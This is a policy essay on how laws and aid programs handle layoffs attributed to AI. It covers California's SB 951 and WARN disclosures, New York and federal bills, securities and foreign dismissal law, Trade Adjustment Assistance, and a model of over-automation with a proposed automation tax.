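The law doesn't define "substantial". One employer might apply the word to any job where AI noticeably influenced the decision, and another only to jobs where AI was the main factor. In the example, the first would report 65 losses and the second 35.

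The wording also limits which effects of AI count. The technology must be "replacing or automating employment positions", so a company that cuts staff to pay for data centers has nothing to disclose, and neither does a translation agency whose clients have switched to a chatbot. It is less clear whether employers must disclose cuts made before the technology takes over the work. They must list functions that it "will" automate, which suggests a definite plan is enough. But a company with only a general hope that AI will cover the work would struggle to name the type of system.

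The July version still required a notice when an employer permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. The final law drops this requirement and instead calls for a single state report on AI and hiring, due by January 1, 2028. The report may recommend a notice requirement, and for that purpose the law defines an AI hiring stop more loosely, as one that AI caused "in whole or in part". However, the department has to include only one of four listed items in the report, and it could choose the summary of existing research.

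According to Giella, the law takes effect in July 2027. The enacted text contains no start date, and most California laws take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them.

Another law that Newsom signed the same day, Senate Bill 947, deals with AI's role in deciding who loses a job. It has two rules, each with its own causal standard. An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, Xinhua reports. If the employer relies on one "primarily", a person has to corroborate the decision with relevant information. An employer who describes an automated ranking as one of several factors managers considered may avoid both rules.

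### Connecticut, New York and Congress

Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, which took effect in October 2026, also adds a disclosure to layoff notices. According to Giella, employers must say whether a reduction is "connected to AI deployment or other technological changes". A connection is easier to establish than a cause. The company in the example would have to answer yes, but the notice wouldn't show whether AI accounted for 10 of the lost jobs or 80. A factory that cut jobs after installing conventional robots would also answer yes.

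New York's legislature went further in June 2026 with the AI Labor Information Act, which would require annual reports whether or not there had been a mass layoff. It would apply to listed companies and to businesses with more than 50 employees. The bill's text, *An Act to amend the labor law* (New York State Senate, 2026), would require each business to estimate how many people had lost their jobs or some of their hours "due in full or in part to use of artificial intelligence". Each business would also estimate gains in jobs and hours by the same standard, as well as the number of positions it had decided not to refill.

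That would include the small layoffs and unfilled posts that ordinary layoff notices miss. If the company in the example had also left 40 posts vacant partly because of AI, its report would show 80 people displaced and 40 positions unfilled. It would still omit jobs the company would have created but never did. The bill also doesn't limit the estimates to people who work in New York, so a multinational might report jobs lost in Texas or India.

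The New York bill is broad about how much AI must contribute to a job loss but narrower about how it must contribute, because the loss has to be due to the "use" of AI. A business that cuts staff because it expects to use AI next year could argue that no use has taken place yet. California's law might count that layoff if the business had a definite plan to use AI.

Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of 2026 to sign or veto the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). *Full list* (Clark, 2026) reports that in November she vetoed a different AI bill, which would have required generative AI systems to warn users about inaccurate answers. No decision on the labor bill had been reported by the start of December. If she signs it in December without changes, it takes effect immediately, and the first reports, covering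 2026, are due on March 1, 2027. Businesses would then have to reconstruct a year of decisions that they may not have recorded with AI's role in mind.

Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and three House members introduced a version in June 2026. Under the bill, businesses and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs related to AI, and the department would publish a summary. A single national definition would allow comparisons between states, which isn't possible if California counts layoffs substantially caused by AI and Connecticut counts layoffs connected to it.

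| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | AI's required role | Record of the 100-job layoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 951, early version | Replaced | Whole or main cause | 35 jobs |
| SB 951, June version | Replaced | Whole cause | None, because 10 jobs fall short of the 50 required |
| SB 951, final version | Signed | Whole or substantial cause | 65 jobs, if "substantial" includes secondary reasons |
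| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | In force | A connection | A connection to technology |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Passed by the legislature | Any part | 80 jobs |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Before Congress | "AI-related" | Depends on the definition Congress adopts |

### Penalties and the incentive to stay silent

An employer that gives no Cal/WARN notice risks a civil penalty of up to $500 a day and owes each worker up to 60 days of back pay and benefits. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* points out that the new law left those penalties unchanged. They apply to employers that fail to give notice, whereas one that files on time but leaves out AI has given an incomplete notice. A court might treat that notice as invalid, but the law sets no separate fine for the omission. Workers would also find it hard to show how the omission harmed them,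 because they still had their 60 days.

New York's bill has a similar weakness. A business that doesn't report could owe up to $500 a day, or $182,500 for a full year, but it would have 90 days to correct the violation and might then pay nothing. If a business files a report of zero, the state would have to prove that zero wasn't a genuine estimate before penalizing it, and for that it would need its own estimate of what the business would have done without AI.

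Employers gain nothing by admitting that AI was a cause. In California, the admission adds a conspicuous heading to the notice and puts the layoff in a public summary, while the workers get the same notice period as everyone else. The June version would have given employers even more reason to stay silent, because it gave only workers displaced by AI first claim on other jobs. Dropping that right made the law less useful to displaced workers, but probably made employers more likely to answer honestly.

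California's Labor Commissioner can check an employer's claims by examining its books and records. A notice that names job functions and a type of system gives an inspector something specific to look for, so a false claim that AI was responsible is easier to expose than a failure to mention AI. If an employer leaves AI out, the inspector's best lead may be what the company told its investors.

### Employers' objections

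The main objection, in the Business Council of New York State's *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)*, is that separating AI's effect from those of the economy, routine restructuring and market shifts is "operationally impossible". The council, which lobbies for more than 3,200 members, thinks fining businesses over numbers they can't isolate is unfair. It also fears that businesses could reveal trade secrets by describing how they use AI, and it expects federal law to override the state's rules soon.

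Separating causes is difficult, but the bill calls for an estimate, and executives already make such estimates when it suits them, as Klarna's did for its assistant. The objection is strongest against New York's "in part" standard. Once most office staff use AI for something, a cautious employer could list nearly every lost job and a less cautious one could list none, and both could defend their choice.

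The risk to trade secrets looks smaller because New York's public report would contain combined figures by industry, region and size of business, and the bill doesn't require the state to publish individual submissions. If an industry has only one large employer in a region, that employer could still be easy to identify.

Cost is a stronger objection to some versions than to others. California's Employment Development Department estimated that the April version would cost it $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run, according to the California Legislature's *SB 951* (2026). The final law requires less of the department and of employers, who add a few items to a notice they were already writing. New York's annual report would be a new task for every covered business, including those that laid off nobody.

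The California Chamber of Commerce also objected to the timing. In May, Newsom had ordered state agencies to review Cal/WARN within 180 days, by mid-November, and the chamber wanted legislators to wait for the results. Newsom signed the bill about seven weeks before that deadline. In a letter quoted in the committee's analysis, the unions answered that the state needed data before it could plan a response, and called the bill a "small, but crucial first step". That is a good argument for collecting data, but the data wouldn't help much if employers have no reason to answer accurately.

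### When a claim about AI misleads investors

US securities law lets investors and the SEC challenge employers' statements after they are made. Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, must show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors. They must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. The SEC can bring a case without proving reliance or loss.

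Whether investors can challenge an executive's claim about AI in court depends heavily on how it is phrased. "Our software now handles the work of the 1,000 people who left" describes the present, so a court can compare it with the company's records. "We expect AI to let us run with fewer people" is a forecast. Federal law protects many forecasts from private lawsuits if the company adds meaningful warnings, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. This makes anticipatory cuts, which are already the hardest to classify, the hardest to challenge in court as well.

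Even a false statement about AI may not matter enough to investors to support a case. If a company correctly says it will save $100 million in wages but wrongly credits AI, its shareholders still get the savings. The case is much stronger if the AI explanation concealed something that affects the company's value, such as a collapse in orders. Courts accept that a company can harm investors by keeping an inflated share price from falling, even if its false statement didn't raise the price. Citing AI instead of admitting to weak sales would keep the price up in this way.

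The best-known US enforcement cases over exaggerated automation concern products, not layoffs. In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company that had said its voice system eliminated the need for people to take drive-through orders. The agency found that most orders still needed human help. That April, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of telling investors that AI completed purchases when contract workers were doing it by hand. In both cases, investigators could count how many orders needed a person. In a layoff case, they could also check whether software was doing the work, but it would be harder to determine whether the company would have kept the staff without it.

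Companies that say nothing about AI face less risk. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), although a half-truth can. An employer can usually leave AI out of a layoff announcement without breaking the rule, but it may be liable if it gives investors a detailed list of reasons and omits the most important one.

### Redundancy and consultation law

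In many countries, a court deciding whether a dismissal was lawful focuses more on whether the employer still needed the job than on whether AI was the cause. Under British law, a worker is redundant if the employer's need for people to do a particular kind of work has ended or fallen, or if the employer expects it to. A company that needs fewer accountants because of AI meets this test, and so does one that needs fewer because it lost a client. Naming the wrong cause doesn't by itself make the redundancy false. Because the test covers expected reductions, a cut made before the need has fallen can also be a lawful redundancy.

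An employer's stated reason for layoffs matters more during consultation. A British employer planning at least 20 redundancies at one establishment within 90 days must consult workers' representatives and give them its reasons in writing. The representatives can then ask for evidence while the jobs still exist. Australian staff used a similar opportunity to dispute Commonwealth Bank's claim that a bot had reduced calls. A disclosure law such as California's produces statistics after employers have decided on layoffs, whereas consultation lets people who know the work challenge the explanation beforehand.

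French law lists technological change as a ground for economic dismissal, separate from financial difficulties. An employer can therefore have a legal reason to say that technology caused a job loss, even if customers or staff dislike that explanation.

### Chinese rulings on replacement by AI

In two widely reported Chinese cases, employers said openly that AI had replaced a worker, and lost. Beijing's labor authorities published the first in December 2025. A company had switched to collecting map data automatically with AI and dismissed a man who had collected it by hand. Chinese law lets an employer dismiss someone if a major change in "objective circumstances" has made the contract impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on new terms. The company argued that AI was such a change. The arbitrators disagreed, ruling that the company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive,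 could have foreseen the consequences, and could not make the employee bear them.

The second case, from Hangzhou, became public in April 2026. A technology company had told a quality assurance worker that AI could do his job and offered him a lower position with a pay cut of about 40%. He refused, and the company dismissed him. The court ruled the dismissal unlawful, finding that AI had not made his contract impossible to perform and that the alternative job was not a reasonable offer.

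In both cases, the court accepted the employer's account that AI had taken over the work, but held that this was not a sufficient legal reason to dismiss the employee. The rulings don't forbid automation, and employers can still retrain people, offer them reasonable alternative jobs or negotiate their departure. For larger layoffs, Chinese law has a separate procedure that explicitly covers major technological innovation. The employer must first try to change the contracts, consult staff or their union, and report its plan to the authorities. The two rulings don't bind other courts, although the authorities publish such cases as guidance.

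The rulings do make it expensive to cite AI when dismissing one person. Severance in China is normally a month's pay for each year of service, and it doubles if the dismissal is unlawful. An employer would then owe someone with 10 years' service about 20 months' pay instead of 10. A Chinese employer replacing a single worker with AI therefore has a strong incentive to give another reason for the dismissal, such as poor performance, if it thinks it can persuade a court.

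## Directing help and regulation when the cause is uncertain

A government can help someone who has lost a job without knowing whether AI was the cause. It can't pay a benefit reserved for people displaced by AI without deciding who those people are. Policies differ a good deal in what officials have to find out:

| Policy | What officials have to establish |
|---|---|
| Aid reserved for workers displaced by AI | That AI caused the job loss |
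| Tax on automation | How much work a firm has handed from people to machines |
| Unemployment insurance | That the person lost a job and is looking for another |
| Wage insurance | The person's old and new pay |
| General retraining | That the person qualifies for a course |
| Enforcement against false reasons | What the employer said and what it knew |

Employment and securities law can punish pretext, a false reason that hides the real one. Suppose a company tells investors that AI replaced 100 people, but an internal plan shows that it chose 80 of them to lay off before it had considered AI. A regulator can prove the statement false without estimating how many jobs AI eliminated. Such a case may compensate investors or a wrongly dismissed employee, but it does nothing for people who lost work to AI at companies that told the truth.

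### If aid follows employers' labels

In the earlier example of two invented firms, the first blamed AI for 100 job cuts but would have made 80 of them anyway, so AI caused 20. The second left 40 posts unfilled because of AI. AI therefore harmed 60 people across the two firms.

If the government pays everyone whose employer blamed AI, 100 people get aid. AI harmed only 20 of them, and the other 40 people it harmed get nothing.

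Now suppose officials investigate each of the 100 job losses. They approve 15 of the 20 that AI caused and mistakenly approve 8 of the other 80. Only 23 people get aid, and most of them lost their jobs because of AI, but the program reaches 15 of the 60 people harmed instead of 20. Officials may not be able to investigate job by job, because the firm may not know which 20 people it would have kept without AI. In that case, officials would have to approve or reject the layoff as a whole.

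| Who gets aid | Recipients | Recipients harmed by AI | Share of the 60 reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone whose employer blamed AI | 100 | 20 | 33% |
| Those who pass an imperfect check of each job | 23 | 15 | 25% |
| Those who pass a perfect check of each job | 20 | 20 | 33% |
| Whole layoffs of which AI was the main cause | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Everyone looking for work, whatever the cause | 140 | 60 | 100% |

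Even a perfect check reaches only a third of the people harmed. The second firm never hired the other 40, so they have no layoff for an official to investigate. The last row includes them if they are still looking for work, but in a real economy it would also include millions of people AI hadn't affected.

Some politicians already use employers' attributions of job losses to AI, and looser attributions, as a measure of harm. Representative Valerie Foushee's *Congressional Report into AI’s Impact on American Jobs (2025)* counts 54,694 jobs lost in 2025 for which employers cited AI. It also lists companies with "significant layoffs linked to AI restructuring", and five of them (UPS, Microsoft, Amazon, Verizon and Accenture) account for about 101,000 cuts. Nearly 48,000 of those cuts were at UPS, and the report describes them as part of a turnaround plan. An aid program based on this list would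 pay far more people than one based on employers' statements.

Basing aid on an employer's stated reason for layoffs would also lead more companies to cite AI, because citing it would get their former staff a benefit at public expense.

### How officials decided that imports had caused a layoff

The United States has tried this kind of targeting before with Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which Congress created in 1962 to give retraining and extra income to people who lost their jobs because of imports. Much depended on the causal test, according to Leibenluft (2026) in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*. At first, workers had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. In more than six years, officials received 26 applications and approved none.

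In 1974, Congress loosened the test so that imports needed only to have "contributed importantly" to the job loss, and officials certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. In 1981, after a surge in claims, Congress replaced this with a "substantial cause" test, under which imports had to matter at least as much as any other cause, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The Reagan administration also judged claims more harshly. The approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981 and 1982. The mix of applications may have changed too, but the role of imports in the economy can hardly have shrunk that much in a year.

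Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, explains how the later process worked. A group of at least three workers, their employer, a union or a state career center filed a petition. An investigator in Washington then asked the company for confidential data, with the power to subpoena it, and looked for one of three things:

- the company's sales had fallen because of competing imports
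- the company had moved production abroad
- the company supplied, or bought from, a firm that met one of the first two conditions (from 2002)

If the investigator approved the petition, everyone who lost a job at that plant during a period of about three years qualified. Officials didn't have to decide which workers would have kept their jobs without imports. But a company might dismiss more workers if it knew they would get benefits.

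Investigators usually decided within 60 days, but Leibenluft reports that workers often waited months or years between losing their jobs and getting help, partly because someone first had to file a petition. Balcazar and Lee (2024) argue that such delays weaken people's confidence that the government can protect them from the effects of trade, and with it their support for trade.

Trade Adjustment Assistance also failed to reach most of the people it was meant to help. Economists estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, the program covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

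### Whether the help worked

TAA had a poor reputation, partly because of an evaluation for the Labor Department. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants with similar unemployed people outside the program. After four years, participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings, but they hadn't made up the income they lost while training. The evaluation put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. But it followed people for only four years, and many of them finished training during the Great Recession.

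Hyman made a better comparison, between workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators and workers whose petitions went to strict ones. Some investigators approved far more petitions than others, even within the same industry, and which investigator got a petition was close to random. The two groups should therefore have been similar, except that more workers in the lenient group got help. Any later difference in earnings was probably due to the program.

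Using records of about 300,000 workers, Hyman estimated that those who took up the benefits gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training but had earned about $50,000 more in total after ten years. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. The annual advantage had disappeared by the end of the ten years. Given the program's costs, the gains amounted to a return of between 0% and 9.1% a year, which Hyman considers a lower bound.

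This is good evidence that the program helped, at least in the stand-alone and often rural factories that dominate the sample. The estimate mainly reflects borderline petitions, which a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would reject. If those workers gained $50,000, retraining seems to help people even when officials can't agree on why they lost their jobs.

Wage insurance, a TAA benefit for older workers, also did well. It pays part of the difference between someone's old and new pay when they take a lower-paid job. Leibenluft describes a study by Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive that compared workers just above and just below the minimum age of 50. Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8% to 17% during the first two years, and raised total earnings over four years by $18,000. The government got back more than it spent. TAA paid this benefit only to workers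 who lost their jobs because of trade, but wage insurance can work without knowing why a job ended.

Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) lapse, and since July 1, 2022, the Labor Department hasn't been allowed to investigate new petitions. By December 2024, 995 petitions were waiting, covering 150,058 workers by the petitioners' estimates, according to the fact sheet *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024). Some workers with approved petitions also got nothing, because they still had their jobs when the program ended. In March 2026, Representative Linda Sánchez announced a bill to revive the program in *Sánchez introduces bill to renew Trade Adjustment Assistance, help displaced workers* (2026). The bill is still in committee, according to LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026).

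### What carries over to AI

Proving that AI caused a layoff would usually be harder than proving that imports did, because imports and relocated production lines are easier to trace than AI's effect on a team's work. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) investigators disagreed even about whether imports had caused a layoff.

Petitions also suit a factory closure better than the loss of office jobs one or two at a time. A person who loses a job alone can't form a group of three, and an applicant who never got an offer has no former employer to name in a petition.

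One alternative is to look at the occupation instead of the employer. The Century Foundation proposed extending TAA to technology, with the Labor Department keeping a list of affected occupations to help decide who qualifies. Leibenluft similarly suggests that people in high-risk occupations should qualify automatically when they lose their jobs. This would be much faster, and the government could also include people who trained for a listed occupation but never found work in it. But officials would have to choose which occupations to list, and different exposure scores would produce quite different lists. Some people who lost their jobs for reasons other than AI would also qualify, such as an accountant whose firm lost a client, and a warehouse worker dismissed because of AI might not.

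### Help that doesn't depend on the cause

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to help people whatever the cause. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason". Leibenluft also wants most help to be universal, with targeted aid as a supplement. He points out that it would be perverse to give much more to a well-paid worker who loses a job to AI than to a low-paid worker who loses one for another reason.

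In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill that would expand unemployment benefits regardless of whether AI had caused the unemployment, although he presented it as preparation for job losses from AI. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that the bill would set national minimum standards for benefits and cover more kinds of workers. Benefits could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now.

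Aid triggered by overall unemployment can miss harm to a small group. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR. Even if AI caused that whole increase, the national rate would barely change. Many new graduates also can't claim ordinary unemployment benefits because they haven't worked enough to qualify. A lower trigger for particular age groups, or an allowance for first-time jobseekers, would reach more of them without requiring proof that AI caused their unemployment.

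The main argument against universal help is the cost. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, when at least 16 million Americans lost jobs. A fund of $1 billion would give about $7,000 to each person in the first group but only about $60 to each person in the second. The real gap is smaller, because many people who lose a job soon find another and need little help. A government can save money by concentrating on people who have been out of work for six months or have taken a large pay cut, since it can check both far more easily than whether AI caused the job loss.

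There is still a case for some targeting. Someone whose occupation is shrinking may need a new career, while someone whose employer went bankrupt may only need a new employer. Leibenluft notes that job losses from trade seem to have done more damage in some respects than other job losses. But a career adviser can see that an occupation is shrinking without knowing whether the reason is AI, offshoring or falling demand.

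### The argument for taxing automation

The policies discussed so far are for people who have already lost out. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that the government should also slow automation itself, because competition can push firms to automate more than is good even for their owners.

This example of their argument uses their illustrative proportions. Seven identical firms sell to the same market. A task costs $100 if a person does it and $30 if AI does, so automating it saves $70. The worker who loses the task makes up 30% of that $100 from other sources, and so loses $70 of income overall. Workers spend half their income in this market, so its sales fall by $35.

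The seven firms share that loss equally, so the firm that automated the task loses only $5 in sales, and its six rivals together lose the other $30. The firm that automated still comes out $65 ahead.

Automation also gets harder as it spreads. Suppose the cost of fitting AI into the business rises steadily from nothing for the first task to $100 for the last. Each firm then automates until the next task would cost $65 to integrate, which happens at 65% of its tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full $35 in lost sales and stop at 35%. In general:

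share each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k

share that is best for all the firms together = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

Here s is the saving per task ($70), ℓ is the lost sales per task ($35), N is the number of firms (7) and k is the integration cost of the last task ($100).

If all seven firms limited automation to 35% of tasks, each would make $4.50 more profit per task in its business, automated or not. But a firm that did this alone would make $4.50 less, because it would give up its own savings and still suffer from its rivals' layoffs. So all seven automate 65%, even though they can all see the problem. More competitors make it worse, since each bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A monopolist would bear all of the lost sales and so would stop at 35%.

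In the model, a tax of $30 per automated task corrects excessive automation by charging each firm for the sales its rivals lose. Each firm then automates 35% of its tasks. A universal basic income would not correct it, because it raises sales without changing how much a firm saves by automating one more task. A profit tax would not either, because it takes the same percentage however much the firm automates. Retraining and wage insurance help somewhat, because people who recover more of their income keep spending.

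### Objections to the tax

The logic is sound, but the result depends heavily on where the saved money goes. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits in the market. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption and show that the problem disappears if owners spend a large enough share there. With the numbers above, that share is 50%, the same as for workers. Owners probably spend a smaller share of their income than workers, so some problem may remain. But the model has only one market, so it leaves out money that owners spend or invest elsewhere. It also leaves out central banks, which can cut interest rates when spending falls across the economy.

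If displaced workers end up in better-paid jobs, automation increases spending, firms automate too little, and the right policy is to subsidize automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely, since workers displaced in the past usually suffered large and lasting losses.

Another model, in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, supports nearly the opposite policy. In it, cheap AI lets firms expand, and people fill some of the new positions. Raising the price of AI from 70% to 100% of the human wage more than doubled AI's effect on unemployment, from 4.1 to 9.2 percentage points. A tax that made AI more expensive could therefore do harm. But this model also has odd features, such as AI "workers" that win jobs partly because they can keep applying without getting tired, and it leaves out the lost spending that is central to *The AI Layoff Trap*. Neither model is reliable enough to use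 for setting a tax rate.

The tax is also hard to administer because officials must measure how many tasks a firm has automated, though they don't need to know why a particular person lost a job. In the model, every automated task displaces one worker, but in a real office the same software might replace one person and help another do more. A tax on displacement should apply only to the first use. To tell the two uses apart, officials would have to work out what the firm would have done without AI.

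A tax on AI use can be collected without establishing which harms AI caused. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar announced a bill against AI-driven mass unemployment (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). It would tax tokens, the small pieces of text in which companies measure AI use, and spend the money on work such as housing construction and child care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Tokens are easy to count, but a hospital that uses AI to check prescriptions would pay the same per token as a company that uses it to replace call center workers, so the tax would discourage both uses.

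Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe "a structural vulnerability rather than diagnosing an active crisis". If they are right about the mechanism, mass layoffs should coincide with falling profits in competitive industries, but displacement hasn't yet been large enough to test that. They also warn that a tax in one country could push automation abroad. Their paper opens with Block's layoffs and other cuts that employers attributed to AI. These cuts are weak evidence that the race to automate has begun, but the model doesn't depend on them.

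### The cost of being wrong in either direction

A government that blames AI for job losses it didn't cause may restrict a useful technology and leave the real cause unaddressed. It could also hurt the people it means to protect. The AI assistant that sped up call center work helped novices most, raising their productivity by 30%, according to SIEPR. Limiting such tools would take that help away from beginners, and it wouldn't get them jobs if companies had stopped hiring them because of high interest rates.

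AI can leave many people without work even when most claims about it are false, as at the two invented firms. Exaggeration by many employers therefore doesn't show that AI does little harm. If AI accounts for even a tenth of the estimated 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, that is 150,000, more than all the cuts employers blamed on AI in the first 11 months of 2026. Waiting for certainty also does harm, because long unemployment does lasting damage to people's earnings and health.

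How sure a government needs to be that AI caused a harm depends on the policy. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost $3 billion in lost output, and would prevent $4 billion of harm if AI is the cause and none if it isn't. The restriction is worth adopting only if the chance that AI is the cause is above 75%. Wage insurance needs no such threshold, because it helps people who take a pay cut whether or not AI caused it. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about AI does not justify failing to help workers now. That argument holds for wage insurance and better unemployment benefits, but it is much weaker for an automation tax, which could reduce employment if its supporters are wrong about the cause.
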